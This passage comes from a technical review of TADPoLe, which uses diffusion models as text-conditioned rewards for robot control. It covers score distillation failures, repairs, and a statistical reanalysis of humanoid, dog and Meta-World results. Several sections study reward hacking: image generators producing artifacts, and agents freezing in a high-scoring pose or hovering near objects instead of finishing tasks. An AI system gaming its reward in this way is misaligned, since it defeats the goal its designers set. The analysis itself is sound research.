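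Both accounts could be right, since one concerns the variance of the updates and the other concerns where they lead on average.

### The most probable image

Finding the true peak wouldn't guarantee a good image either. Suppose, for simplicity, that a latent for a 512-pixel frame has 16,384 entries, each an independent standard normal. The density is highest when every entry is zero, but a random latent's length is almost always within a few units of 128, the square root of 16,384. The all-zero latent has a density about e^8192 times higher than a typical one, yet random sampling would almost never produce anything like it, because there are so many more latents with lengths near 128 than near zero.

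Something similar happens in real models. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images with the highest likelihood under diffusion models and found that they were blurry. Some search settings produced unnatural cartoons that still had higher likelihoods than regular samples, although the training data contained no cartoons. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) found that DenseFlow, a different type of generative model, gave very high likelihoods to sketches and other unusual pictures, and higher likelihoods to a set of deliberately atypical images than to highly photorealistic ones.

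A policy rewarded for low denoising error would have the same incentive to produce plain frames. The subtraction in TADPoLe's reconstruction term should remove most of this incentive, but it introduces an incentive to produce exaggerated frames, as in the toy case.

### Objects with several faces

A 3D dog made with SDS may have a face on every side. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), traces it to the KL divergence that SDS minimises. Let q be the distribution of noisy versions of the rendered image, and p the model's distribution of noisy images for the prompt. Then

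KL(q ‖ p) = −H(q) − E[log p(z | c)]

where the average is over noisy images z drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out it is. For a single scene and a given camera position, q is a Gaussian centred on a·x with variance b² in each entry. Changing the scene moves the centre but leaves the spread as it was, so H(q) is constant. Minimising the divergence is then the same as maximising the average log-likelihood of each view by itself.

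This objective doesn't require the views to differ. For example, suppose four cameras surround a dog, and an image model gives the front view a probability of 0.55 and the left, right and back views 0.15 each.

| What the four cameras see | Average log-probability | Entropy of the views | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| front, front, front, front | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
| front, left, right, back | −1.57 | 1.39 | −0.19 |

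The dog with four faces has the higher likelihood. Adding the entropy of the whole set of views reverses the ranking, which is the idea behind the fix that Wang and colleagues propose. But if the front view had a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the dog with four faces would still score slightly higher even with the entropy term, at −0.36 against −0.43.

Poole and colleagues had already reduced the problem by adding "front view", "side view" or "back view" to the prompt, depending on the camera's position. Their simplest version, without these additions, produced a bulldog with several faces and flat geometry. It still scored highest of all their versions when they used CLIP to evaluate the unshaded colour images.

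DreamFusion also rebuilt Dream Fields, which optimises a CLIP score, and measured how often CLIP matched a rendered object to the right caption. The rebuilt system scored 99.9% with the CLIP model used in training. With a different CLIP model it scored 78.6%, above DreamFusion's 75.1%. But on renders without colour, which show only the object's shape, its score fell to 1.3%, while DreamFusion scored 42.5%. Testing with a different model can therefore still miss poor shapes if the test uses the same kind of image as the reward.

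Hollow faces arise for the same reason as the flat painted squirrel. A face that curves inward, like the inside of a mask, can look normal from the front in the right lighting.

### Repairs and what they fix

Poole and colleagues also found that SDS gave nearly the same object whatever the random starting point. In *Repulsive Latent Score Distillation for Solving Inverse Problems*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2024) explain that independent runs from the same starting position all move to the same peak. Their method optimises several images together and adds a force that pushes similar ones apart. This increases diversity at the expense of quality, and the strength of the force controls the trade-off.

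Each of the other main repairs changes a different part of the update:

| Repair | Change to SDS | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational score distillation (VSD) | replaces e0 with the prediction of a second network, trained on renders of the current scene | sharp detail at ordinary guidance | costly, and unstable at low guidance |
| Entropic score distillation | adds the entropy of all the views together | fewer extra faces | also needs a second network |
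| Score distillation via inversion (SDI) | runs DDIM backwards from the render to get the noise | less blur and over-saturation | several extra network runs per step |
| Mean-shift distillation | replaces the update direction | settles nearer to the real data | needs a full sampling run per step |
| RewardSDS | gives more weight to noise draws that another model scores highly | closer match to the prompt | depends on that other model |

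VSD doesn't solve the Janus problem. For a single scene, its objective also reduces to the likelihood of each view, so Wang and colleagues' argument applies to it.

Mean-shift distillation uses the diffusion model to generate a new image with an extra pull towards the current one, then moves the current image towards the new one. At a peak of the slightly smoothed density, the new images average to the current one, so the optimisation has a natural stopping point. Thamizharasan and colleagues compared the methods on toy data with an ideal denoiser, and on 2D images with Stable Diffusion. Precision is the share of results that fall where the data lies, and recall is the share of the data that the results cover. FID measures how far the results are from images made with DDIM, so lower is better.

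| Method | Toy precision | Toy recall | FID with Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM (ordinary generation) | 0.97 | 0.93 | – |
| SDS | 0.08 | 0.03 | 198.9 |
| VSD | 0.05 | 0.02 | 130.2 |
| SDI | 0.27 | 0.01 | 166.2 |
| Mean-shift | 0.92 | 0.33 | 114.1 |

Mean-shift distillation puts samples in the right places but covers only a third of the data. It also needed two heuristics to remain stable with Stable Diffusion, so its theory applies only approximately there. The results in the other rows depend on the setting. For example, SDI's precision on the same toy data was 0.97 with a learned denoiser and no guidance.

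*RewardSDS*, by Chachy, Yariv and Benaim (2025), draws several noise arrays for each render, denoises each noisy version and scores the results with a separate model such as ImageReward, which predicts human preferences. In a study with 50 raters, scores for images made from everyday captions in the MS-COCO dataset rose from 2.85 to 3.93 out of 5 for matching the text, and from 2.66 to 3.18 for realism. For 3D objects, text matching rose from 3.51 to 4.21 and realism from 3.14 to 3.79. The fastest setting took 67 seconds per image instead of 45.

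In Chachy and colleagues' table, weighting the noise by predicted aesthetic quality lowered the CLIP score from 27.93 to 27.30, which means the images matched their captions slightly less well. This is an exception to their statement that optimising for one scoring model also improved the scores from the others.

Only some of these repairs would make sense for a TADPoLe-style reward. Anyone who already trusts ImageReward could more simply use it as the reward. SDI's noise is more promising because running DDIM backwards is deterministic, so a frame would get the same reward on every visit. But a ten-step inversion would add at least ten network runs to the two that TADPoLe needs per frame, and nobody seems to have tested this approach.

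### Animation and physical simulation

In *Articulated Kinematics Distillation from Video Diffusion Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 3D animals and people skeletons, rendered them as video and used SDS with CogVideoX-5B to adjust the joint angles in every frame. The method is close to Video-TADPoLe, except that it sets the joint angles directly, without forces or muscles. One animation took about 25 hours on a single A100 graphics card.

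The skeleton prevents many of the failures of free-form 3D generation, because legs can't merge or change length. But the feet often floated above the ground or slid along it. Li and colleagues say that video models can't guide such fine placement. Rendering a checkerboard floor helped. An automatic video rater gave an ostrich 0.294 for physical plausibility with the floor and 0.107 without it. The researchers also penalised jerky movement, partly to counter the noise in the SDS updates.

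The same automatic rater gave the videos 0.81 for matching their text, compared with 0.40 for TC4D, an earlier system. But human raters preferred the new animations in only 53% of comparisons for text match and plausibility, and in 51% for amount of motion. Li and colleagues also started the animations with a constant forward speed, so they are weak evidence that a video model can be used to train a body to move forwards.

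To remove the floating and sliding, Li and colleagues searched for joint controls that made a simulated skeleton follow the finished animation under gravity and friction. This required differentiating through thousands of simulation steps, and they had to limit the gradients every few tens of steps to keep them from exploding. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it doesn't need the simulator's gradients. TADPoLe also applies the physics from the start instead of correcting an impossible motion afterwards.

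*MotionPhysics*, by Wang, Zadrożny and colleagues (2026), uses a video model to tune material properties such as stiffness. A language model proposes values within realistic ranges, a differentiable simulator produces a video from them, and the video model's score is used to refine them. Plain SDS gave inconsistent results for the same motion when the object's colour or shape changed, for example when a bird was blue instead of red or had no tail. Wang and colleagues therefore pass the encoded video through a small network that learns to smooth out such differences, and they randomly perturb shape and colour during optimisation. TADPoLe has no such correction, so its reward for a motion may also depend on the body's appearance.

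Some recent work on humanoid control uses a diffusion model's denoising error directly as a reward, but without images or text. In Score-Matching Motion Priors, which *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes, the model learns from recorded motions and scores the policy's motions at a fixed set of noise levels. According to *FMP* (2026), the learned model in such methods rewards natural movement, while a separate task reward determines which movement to make and when. TADPoLe uses one score for both purposes. It could still adopt fixed noise levels, which would remove one source of random variation in the reward.

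### What carries over to a policy

A policy can only produce frames that the simulator can render. It therefore can't give the humanoid over-saturated colours, extra heads or faces, a hollow face, a flattened body or blurry surfaces unless these are already in the simulator's model of the body.

A policy also receives one number per frame instead of a correction for every pixel, so reinforcement learning cannot drop the network's Jacobian, as SDS does successfully. On average, it follows the reward's true gradient. If the reward is the negative denoising error, this corresponds to using the full loss gradient, which failed when Poole and colleagues optimised pixels. Restricting the images to simulator frames may make that loss usable, as the motion priors suggest, but the success of SDS is not evidence that it does.

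A scalar reward that matched the SDS objective would take a lot of computation. For an ideal denoiser, the KL divergence at one noise level equals a weighted sum of the denoising errors at all higher levels, so computing the reward would mean scoring each frame at many levels.

The Janus problem has a close counterpart in time, because a single-frame reward adds up the scores of separate frames, much as SDS maximises the likelihood of each camera view separately. Suppose a stride passes through four poses with rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. Walking then averages 0.6 per frame, while holding the first pose gives 0.7. The best policy is to reach the highest-scoring pose and stay there, which may explain why some agents stand still when asked to walk. Scoring windows of several frames helps only if the video model gives a frozen pose a lower score than a moving one.

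The entropy fix for extra faces would mean rewarding variety among the frames of an episode. The entropy bonus in many reinforcement learning algorithms instead rewards variety in the actions, which an agent can achieve by trembling while it holds the same pose.

The reward could also still favour familiar views. If most photographs of a kneeling person show the front, a humanoid may get a higher reward by turning to face the camera, even though the prompt doesn't ask for this. Moving the camera around the agent during training would stop it from gaining reward by facing a fixed direction, but it might then learn to turn with the camera if it can observe the camera's position.

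At high guidance, SDS mostly follows the difference ec − eu until that difference averages to zero, whereas TADPoLe's alignment term rewards a larger difference. In the toy case, the average difference is zero at x = 5.33, where the alignment term is also lowest. Real networks may not behave like the toy denoisers, but the quality of 3D objects made with high guidance still doesn't show that a large difference indicates a good frame.

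Noise remains a problem in both SDS and reinforcement learning. SDS can average its random updates over thousands of steps on one scene (15,000 in DreamFusion). Policy training also averages over many frames, but it has to separate the effect of the noise from the effects of the policy's changing actions.

### Reward hacking in image generation

Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect reward makes the result worse by the standard the reward was supposed to represent. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) measured it by training Janus-Pro, an image generator, on three rewards. HPS predicts human preference, GDino uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, and ORM uses a vision-language model to judge whether the image matches the prompt.

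Each reward mainly improved scores of its own kind. Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores and produced vivid colours and striking backgrounds, but it lowered prompt-matching scores. Training on GDino or ORM raised prompt-matching scores, lowered aesthetic scores and produced simpler scenes centred on the objects. Combining HPS with GDino moderated these changes but didn't remove the problem. All the rewards led to distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies.

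Hong and colleagues then tested whether the rewards could detect such artifacts. They collected 202 pairs of images, with an artifact in one image of each pair. Random scoring would rate the clean image higher half the time. They also built a detector, ArtifactReward, which scored the clean image higher 80% of the time, and added it to the training. The realism scores below come from WISE, a separate benchmark.

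| Training reward | Prefers the clean image | Realism after training | Realism with ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | – | 0.355 | – |
| HPS | 53% | 0.452 | 0.576 |
| GDino | 58% | 0.410 | 0.555 |
| ORM | 56% | 0.475 | 0.560 |

These percentages count ties as half. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, so artifacts usually did not affect its score.

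All three models trained on flawed rewards scored higher than the original on this benchmark for realism, prompt matching and aesthetics, despite the artifacts in their images. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism further, but it lowered the HPS model's aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547.

Some earlier researchers suggested that methods using the reward's gradient are more prone to hacking than reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, so they didn't test the comparison, but their results show that giving the learner only a single number as its reward doesn't prevent hacking. The simulator is a stronger safeguard for TADPoLe because it rules out duplicated limbs and merged bodies, though a wrong pose can still score well.

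Training length also matters. Hong and colleagues trained for about 3,000 steps but plot only the first 1,200 for HPS because the metrics began to collapse soon afterwards, which a 1,000-step run would not have shown.

Nobody seems to have published a plot of the true reward against the denoising-error reward under prolonged optimisation. Such a plot would be easy to make for standing and walking, which already have hand-written rewards to use as the true reward. It would require training well past the usual two million steps, saving the policy at regular intervals, and scoring frames from every saved policy with the same noise arrays. If the denoising reward kept rising while the hand-written one fell, the policy would be exploiting the diffusion model.

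## Poses and walking learned from the reward

Luo and colleagues used the reward to train the DeepMind Control Suite's humanoid and dog on seven prompts, five for poses and two for walking. They scored standing and both kinds of walking with the suite's hand-written rewards, called ground-truth rewards. They also paid viewers to judge videos of both kinds of walking and of all the poses except standing.

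### How they trained the agents

The learning algorithm is TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model of the environment that predicts an action's result, its immediate reward and the long-term reward. Before each humanoid action, TD-MPC samples 512 sequences of five actions, keeps the 64 that the model rates highest, and samples again around those. It does this 12 times, then carries out the first action of the resulting plan. According to Luo and colleagues, TD-MPC was the first documented algorithm to solve the dog tasks with ground-truth rewards. So if the dog fails to walk with another reward, the reward is more likely to be the cause than the algorithm.

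TD-MPC probably also reduces the effect of the noise in TADPoLe's reward. It learns to predict reward from many past frames, so its prediction for a given pose should approach the average over noise draws, even though each frame gets only one draw. An algorithm without a learned reward model might do worse, but the paper tests only TD-MPC.

Each episode lasts 300 steps instead of the suite's usual 1,000, so two million steps are about 6,700 episodes. Every episode starts from the same joint positions, which makes the tasks easier because the policy never starts from an unfamiliar position. The experiments ran on a single V100 graphics card, and the results are for the policy at the end of training, not the best one from during training.

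The competing rewards were tested with the same algorithm and prompts. For poses, they were the CLIP reward (VLM-RM); LIV, a CLIP-based model further trained on robot videos; and Text2Reward, which uses a language model, here GPT-3.5, to write reward code. The code could use speeds and joint positions, which the image-based rewards could not. For walking, ViCLIP-RM replaced VLM-RM and used a video version of CLIP that takes eight frames at a time.

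### Poses

The suite's rewards are at most 1 per step, so the highest possible score is 300. For "a person standing", TADPoLe scored 254 (standard deviation 9 over five runs), the CLIP reward 247 (17) and the ground-truth reward 288 (5). TADPoLe's lead over CLIP is less than one standard error, so the two are effectively tied. LIV and the GPT-3.5 code both scored about 11.

For the other poses, Luo and colleagues asked 25 people from the survey platform Prolific whether a video matched its prompt. These are the percentages who said yes:

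| Prompt | TADPoLe | CLIP (VLM-RM) | LIV | GPT-3.5 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 60 | 52 | 28 | 4 |
| "a person doing splits" | 84 | 64 | 88 | 0 |
| "a person kneeling" | 64 | 48 | 4 | 0 |
| "a dog standing" | 84 | 16 | 0 | 40 |

The paper's main table shows only a tick or a cross, depending on whether a majority of the 25 votes were yes. TADPoLe is the only reward with a tick for every pose, but CLIP was one vote short of a tick for kneeling, with 12, and got a tick for the lotus position with 13. LIV's humanoid did the splits at least as convincingly as TADPoLe's.

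TADPoLe's lead over CLIP on kneeling, 16 votes to 12, is weak evidence. The same people presumably judged both videos, so only those who accepted one and rejected the other help compare the methods. In the most favourable case for TADPoLe, four people accepted only its video and nobody accepted only CLIP's. If such viewers were equally likely to prefer either video, all four would favour the same one one time in eight. TADPoLe wins much more clearly on the standing dog, with 21 votes to CLIP's 4.

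The viewers apparently saw one video for each reward and prompt, although TADPoLe's results vary between runs. Asking more people about the same video would reduce only part of the uncertainty, so showing videos from several training runs would be more useful. The suite's code also includes a ground-truth reward for standing that could have been used to check the dog result numerically, but the paper doesn't report this score.

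CLIP did much better in the paper by Rocamonde and colleagues, which reported 100% success for the lotus position and the splits as well as for kneeling. These are percentages of the 100 episodes the rater watched per task, not of viewers. The rater counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it.

Rocamonde and colleagues' set-up was also more favourable to CLIP. They used the policy with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, whereas Luo and colleagues used the last policy. Rocamonde and colleagues also gave the humanoid more realistic colours and moved the camera. The humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of episodes with the original colours and camera, 91% with new colours and a new background, and 100% with the new camera position as well. Luo and colleagues mention changes only to the scenery.

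The TADPoLe experiments used the same large CLIP model as Rocamonde and colleagues, which matters because the humanoid never learned to kneel with the three smaller CLIP models that Rocamonde and colleagues tried. Even so, TADPoLe's small lead on kneeling might disappear if the humanoid were rendered better, unless TADPoLe improved too.

Diffusion might have more of an advantage with arm positions. Rocamonde and colleagues got the humanoid to put its hands on its hips in only 64% of episodes, and suspect that CLIP can't detect such a small difference from ordinary standing. A policy trained with TADPoLe learned this pose, but Luo and colleagues checked the result by eye, without using a panel or comparing it with a CLIP policy.

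There is good evidence that TADPoLe's reward can teach poses, including on the dog, for which nobody had tuned the weights. The evidence that it teaches them better than CLIP comes mainly from one dog video.

### Naturalness

Luo and colleagues also showed viewers two videos for the same prompt, one from TADPoLe and one from a competing method, and asked which pose or motion looked more natural. The competing method was VLM-RM for poses and ViCLIP-RM for walking.

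| Prompt | Preferred TADPoLe | Did most viewers accept the competing video as matching the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog standing" | 87.5% | no |
| "a person kneeling" | 70.8% | no |
| "a person in lotus position" | 62.5% | yes |
| "a person doing splits" | 62.5% | yes |
| "a person walking" | 84.0% | yes |
| "a dog walking" | 76.0% | no |

TADPoLe won every comparison, but three of them don't separate naturalness from success at the task. If one dog stands and the other doesn't, viewers may prefer the standing dog whether or not its posture looks natural.

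For the lotus position and the splits, most viewers accepted both videos, and the preference for TADPoLe was small. The percentages for poses fit 24 answers rather than 25, so 62.5% is 15 of 24. If viewers chose at random, TADPoLe would get at least 15 votes about 15% of the time.

Humanoid walking is the best evidence that TADPoLe produces natural motion. Most viewers accepted both the TADPoLe and ViCLIP videos as walking, but 21 of 25 preferred TADPoLe's, which would almost never happen by chance. However, ViCLIP was a weak baseline here because its humanoid stepped sideways with a lopsided posture.

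None of these comparisons includes a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. Comparing against one would be a more useful test, because a hand-written reward can give high scores to gaits that people find unnatural. It's also unclear what makes TADPoLe's agents look natural. The reconstruction term is meant to do this, but no published run leaves it out, and the simulator's physics already rules out many unnatural movements. The results so far show that TADPoLe's humanoid walks more naturally than one trained with ViCLIP, and suggest at most a small advantage over CLIP for poses.

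### Walking

For walking, Luo and colleagues used Video-TADPoLe, which scores short windows of frames. These are the ground-truth scores, with standard deviations over five runs where the paper gives them. The ticks and crosses show whether most viewers thought the video matched the prompt.

| Training reward | Humanoid | Viewers | Dog | Viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 275.1 (9.2) | ✓ | 280.1 (3.1) | ✓ |
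| Video-TADPoLe | 145.6 (48.2) | ✓ | 60.2 (8.8) | ✓ |
| ViCLIP-RM | 25.5 (40.5) | ✓ | 14.7 (9.8) | ✗ |
| GPT-3.5 code | 3.4 | ✗ | 63.2 | ✗ |
| LIV | 0.7 | ✗ | 16.9 | ✗ |

Video-TADPoLe reached 53% of the ground-truth policy's score on the humanoid and 21% on the dog. Luo and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to any image-based reward. The ground-truth reward may require a particular speed, for example, and an agent that learns only from images and text cannot infer that threshold.

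The suite's code multiplies a posture score by a speed factor. The factor is 1/6 for a motionless humanoid and 1/5 for a motionless dog, and it rises linearly to 1 at one metre per second. The humanoid can move in any horizontal direction, but the dog has to move forwards.

A humanoid that stood still would therefore score at most 50, so Video-TADPoLe's humanoid, which averaged 145.6, must have moved rather than just held a mid-stride pose. If its posture was as good as that of TADPoLe's standing policy, its average speed factor was 145.6/254, or about 0.57, which corresponds to roughly half a metre per second. That is a slow walk, but it fits the prompt "a person walking". The humanoid may instead have walked faster for part of the episode and then fallen.

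The dog's result is much harder to interpret. A dog that stood still would score 60, almost exactly what Video-TADPoLe's dog scored. Luo and colleagues report that the dog appears to take steps, and most viewers accepted its video as walking. But the score would fit either good posture with hardly any forward progress or faster movement with worse posture. Average forward speed, measured separately from posture, would show which occurred, but Luo and colleagues don't report it.

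GPT-3.5's reward code scored slightly higher on the dog, but most viewers rejected its video. This supports the argument that ground-truth scores don't capture something people notice. It is weak evidence against reward code in general, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and its code failed on every humanoid task.

Viewers' judgements, by contrast, can be too lenient. Most viewers accepted the ViCLIP humanoid, although it walked sideways and its reward averaged only 25.5, less than a motionless humanoid with perfect posture would get. Walking sideways can't explain the low reward, because the suite rewards movement in any direction. The standard deviation of 40.5 suggests that one or two of the five runs did much better than the rest, and the video may have come from one of those.

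With ViCLIP's reward, the dog moved into a pose and held it for the rest of the episode. In the preprint, Luo and colleagues describe the same failure with the single-image CLIP reward, which also produced a humanoid that stayed upright but hardly moved. A reward that scores frames separately could make an agent hold its best pose, as discussed in the previous section. ViCLIP processes eight frames at once and the dog still froze, so using a video model doesn't by itself prevent this.

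Nobody has shown that Video-TADPoLe avoids freezing because it responds to motion. The paper gives no walking score for the still-image version of TADPoLe, and ViCLIP differs from Video-TADPoLe in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the cause. The reward did teach the humanoid to move, but whether the dog made forward progress remains doubtful.

### Does the reward rise with walking?

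Luo and colleagues plot the Video-TADPoLe reward and the ground-truth reward over the humanoid's training, and report that the two are positively correlated. This is encouraging because the policy didn't raise one at the expense of the other within two million steps. But two quantities that both improve during training will correlate even if they measure different things. A more informative test would compare the five final policies to see whether those with higher denoising rewards also walked better.

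In the plots, the denoising reward ranges from roughly 160 to 240 per episode, while the ground-truth reward starts near zero. The humanoid therefore seems to have received about two thirds of its eventual denoising reward before it could walk. Much of this probably comes from things visible in every frame, such as a human-like body on grass, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the task the humanoid has completed.

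### Repeated runs and outside tests

The paper reports quite different walking scores for what should be the same settings. In the comparison of normalisation methods described earlier, the humanoid scored 226.3 and the dog 81.2 over three runs, while in the main results they scored 145.6 and 60.2 over five runs. Standing scores varied much less, between 254 and 267.

The three humanoid runs can't be a selection from the five. If they were, the other two would have to average about 25 to give the overall mean of 145.6, and the standard deviation would be at least 99 instead of 48. The same reasoning rules out a selection for the dog. At least some of the runs must be different, or the settings differed slightly. The gap on the humanoid is about 2.3 standard errors, which is large for chance alone, and the paper doesn't explain it.

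If the settings were the same, the best estimate would be the average over all eight runs, which is 176 for the humanoid and 68 for the dog. An average of 81.2 would mean at least one dog moved forwards, since a dog standing still earns at most 60.

The tuning described earlier may also have made the walking results better than they would be on a new task. If all four window lengths Luo and colleagues tried were equally good and each had five runs, picking the highest average would add about 22 points to the humanoid's score and 4 to the dog's. This is too little to explain the humanoid's lead over ViCLIP, but it is another reason not to treat 145.6 as precise.

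No other group seems to have published a rerun of the humanoid or dog experiments, and the 2025 follow-up by Luo and colleagues probably reuses the original scores.

*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, from a different group, compares against TADPoLe only on robot-arm tasks. It gives no TADPoLe scores for its two-legged walker and one-legged hopper, which are closer to the humanoid. It tests them with Diffusion Reward, a related method that needs a video model trained on expert recordings. Agents trained with Diffusion Reward scored 776 on making the hopper stand, compared with 646 for agents trained with the environment's own reward, but only 28 on making the walker walk, compared with 640.

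## Manipulation tasks: does the reward lead to the goal?

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects on a table. According to *Meta-World* (2019), the paper that introduced the tasks, the arm typically succeeds when the object is within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 cm. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) adds that, under the original rules, an attempt counts as a success if the object reaches its goal at any point in the episode.

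In Meta-World, an arm succeeds at the drawer task if it knocks the drawer shut, however clumsily, but not if it only hovers convincingly beside it. This makes Meta-World a clearer test than the kneeling task of whether the reward tracks completion of the goal.

### The success signal

Luo and colleagues chose 12 tasks and gave each a short prompt, such as "opening a window". They replaced the benchmark's hand-written reward with TADPoLe's and trained ten agents per task for 700,000 steps. They did the same with the CLIP reward.

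In both cases they also added a sparse success signal, multiplied by 2, so the agent received extra reward when the simulator registered the task as done, which a rendered frame may not show. They took this design from *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023).

In the paper's main table, which covers ten tasks, agents trained with TADPoLe succeeded 50.6% of the time and agents trained with the CLIP reward 25.0%. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that TADPoLe can replace hand-designed feedback. But that table has no row for the success signal alone. The appendix does, and it changes what the comparison means. These are the success rates in percent:

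| Task | Signal alone | Signal + TADPoLe | Signal + CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door opening | 0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Door closing | 99.7 | 100 | 79.7 |
| Drawer opening | 74.7 | 45.3 | 10.0 |
| Drawer closing | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Window opening | 94.3 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Window closing | 93.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| Pushing a coffee mug | 46.3 | 18.6 | 4.0 |
| Button pressing | 86.7 | 73.0 | 30.0 |
| Soccer | 12.7 | 25.0 | 5.3 |
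| Lever pulling | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Peg insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelf placing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average, all twelve** | **50.6** | **42.2** | **20.8** |
| **Average, first ten** | **60.7** | **50.6** | **25.0** |

(The two averages of 50.6 are a coincidence.) On average, the agent did better with no text reward. Judging by the variation between runs, the drop from 50.6% to 42.2% is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. TADPoLe's lead over CLIP in the main table shows that it lowered performance less, which is a much weaker result than it first appears.

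Luo and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the signal alone has the higher average. They argue that TADPoLe is still preferable to CLIP as a text reward and that it solves more tasks than either alternative, including door opening. By this count, TADPoLe had some success on nine tasks, compared with eight each for the signal alone and CLIP.

### Where TADPoLe helped and where it hurt

Success at window closing fell the most, from 93% to 30%. The standard deviation of 45.8 is the largest possible for an average of 30%, so three of the ten agents closed the window every time and seven never did. Success at mug pushing also fell by more than three standard errors. The drops for drawer opening, window opening and button pressing were each less than two standard errors.

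Door opening, by contrast, improved from 0% to 40% success, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Four of the TADPoLe agents always succeeded and six never did. If TADPoLe made no difference, all four successful agents among the 20 runs would be in its group about 4% of the time. This suggests that TADPoLe helped, but door opening was its best result among twelve tasks, and the best of twelve is more likely to look this good by chance than a single task would be.

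Under other conditions, agents can learn to open the door from the success signal alone. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on Meta-World with a different learning algorithm for a million steps. Those trained on this signal alone opened the door in 78% of tests, even though the goal position varied. TADPoLe may therefore have helped with a difficulty specific to TD-MPC or to the shorter training.

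No reward led to any success on peg insertion or shelf placing. Fu and colleagues also got 0% success on peg insertion with every method they tried. They attribute this to the agent having to learn several steps in sequence, first grabbing the object and then moving it to its target.

These failures are informative about the text reward, because an agent receives no success signal until it first succeeds and has only the text reward to guide it until then. The success signal alone scored zero on four tasks, and TADPoLe led to the goal on one of them, door opening.

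But it isn't clear that any reward could have taught the other three tasks in 700,000 steps. Each of the 50 tasks has two hand-written dense rewards, which give feedback at every step (*Meta-World+*, 2025). Training with one of these would have shown what was achievable, but Luo and colleagues report no such runs.

### Why a text reward might get in the way

One explanation is that the agent gets so much reward for staying near the object that it never finishes the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.02 at every step adds up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 in the long run. If the agent receives the success signal only once, hovering beside an open drawer gives a higher return than closing it whenever the open-drawer frames score more than 0.02 above the closed-drawer frames.

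If the agent receives the success signal at every step while the drawer stays closed, closing the drawer earns more reward than hovering, because TADPoLe's own reward is mostly between 0 and 1. The agent could still get stuck hovering if it settled into that behavior before discovering the signal. The paper doesn't specify whether the agent receives the signal at every step.

Fu and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour with a CLIP-style reward. In the window-closing task, the gripper moved close to the window but never touched the handle. In the door-opening task, it moved straight to the position it would have after opening the door, without pulling the door. The paper is inconsistent about whether these agents also received the success signal.

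They also scored recordings of an expert and of a half-trained agent that never succeeded. Some of the half-trained agent's frames scored at least as high as the expert's successful ones.

Another result suggests that the text reward mainly harms exploration. Fu and colleagues' agents succeeded 37% of the time with the signal alone and 28% with an added reward from the CLIP-based model LIV. They then had the agent with the LIV reward take turns within each episode with a second agent, which learned from the signal alone. Success rose to 54%, although the text reward was the same. Presumably the second agent moved the arm out of positions where the first would have stayed.

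Nobody seems to have tested the hovering explanation for TADPoLe by recording where the gripper ends up in failed runs. Huang and colleagues' plots show their reward dropping near the end of two door-opening tasks, which hints that diffusion rewards can have the same fault.

The weight of the text reward may also matter. Fu and colleagues multiplied theirs by 0.05 and used a success signal of 1, while Luo and colleagues used the full text reward and a success signal of 2, a weight ten times larger relative to the signal. Fu and colleagues varied the weight on two tasks and found that large weights usually performed poorly. With the small weight, adding a plain CLIP reward gave 38%, almost the same as the signal alone. The large drops in performance with CLIP in the table above may therefore be partly due to its weight, and a smaller weight might help TADPoLe too.

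Three other explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them directly on TADPoLe's manipulation runs.

*Open and closed states may look alike.* With the signal alone, agents opened and closed the window about equally well. With TADPoLe, they opened it 74% of the time and closed it 30% of the time. This gap could arise because the reward favours frames of an open window under either prompt, or because the handle is easier to see in one task than in the other. The paired clips described earlier would help to distinguish these explanations. Adding more frames may not solve the problem, since the success rate for closing the window was also only 33% with the unadapted video model in Luo and colleagues' follow-up.

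The object may be too small to affect the score, which is a concern for the button. But object size can't explain the whole pattern, because button pressing lost much less than window closing.

*The rendering may be too unfamiliar.* Luo and colleagues note that Meta-World looks quite unlike Stable Diffusion's training images. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, found a related problem when they asked a vision-language model which of two frames was closer to the goal. The model was right 48.5% of the time for door opening and 47.7% for drawer opening, slightly worse than always choosing the first frame. They suspect the cause is the look of the objects, a bright green drawer and a solid black door with an odd handle. But TADPoLe gained most on door opening, so unfamiliar rendering doesn't always ruin a diffusion reward.

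### Potential-based shaping

Adding extra reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and there is a way to do it that can't make hovering the best policy. It starts with a potential Φ, a score for how promising each state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step takes back the potential that the previous step added. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the starting potential:

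(γΦ1 − Φ0) + γ(γΦ2 − Φ1) + γ²(γΦ3 − Φ2) + … = −Φ0

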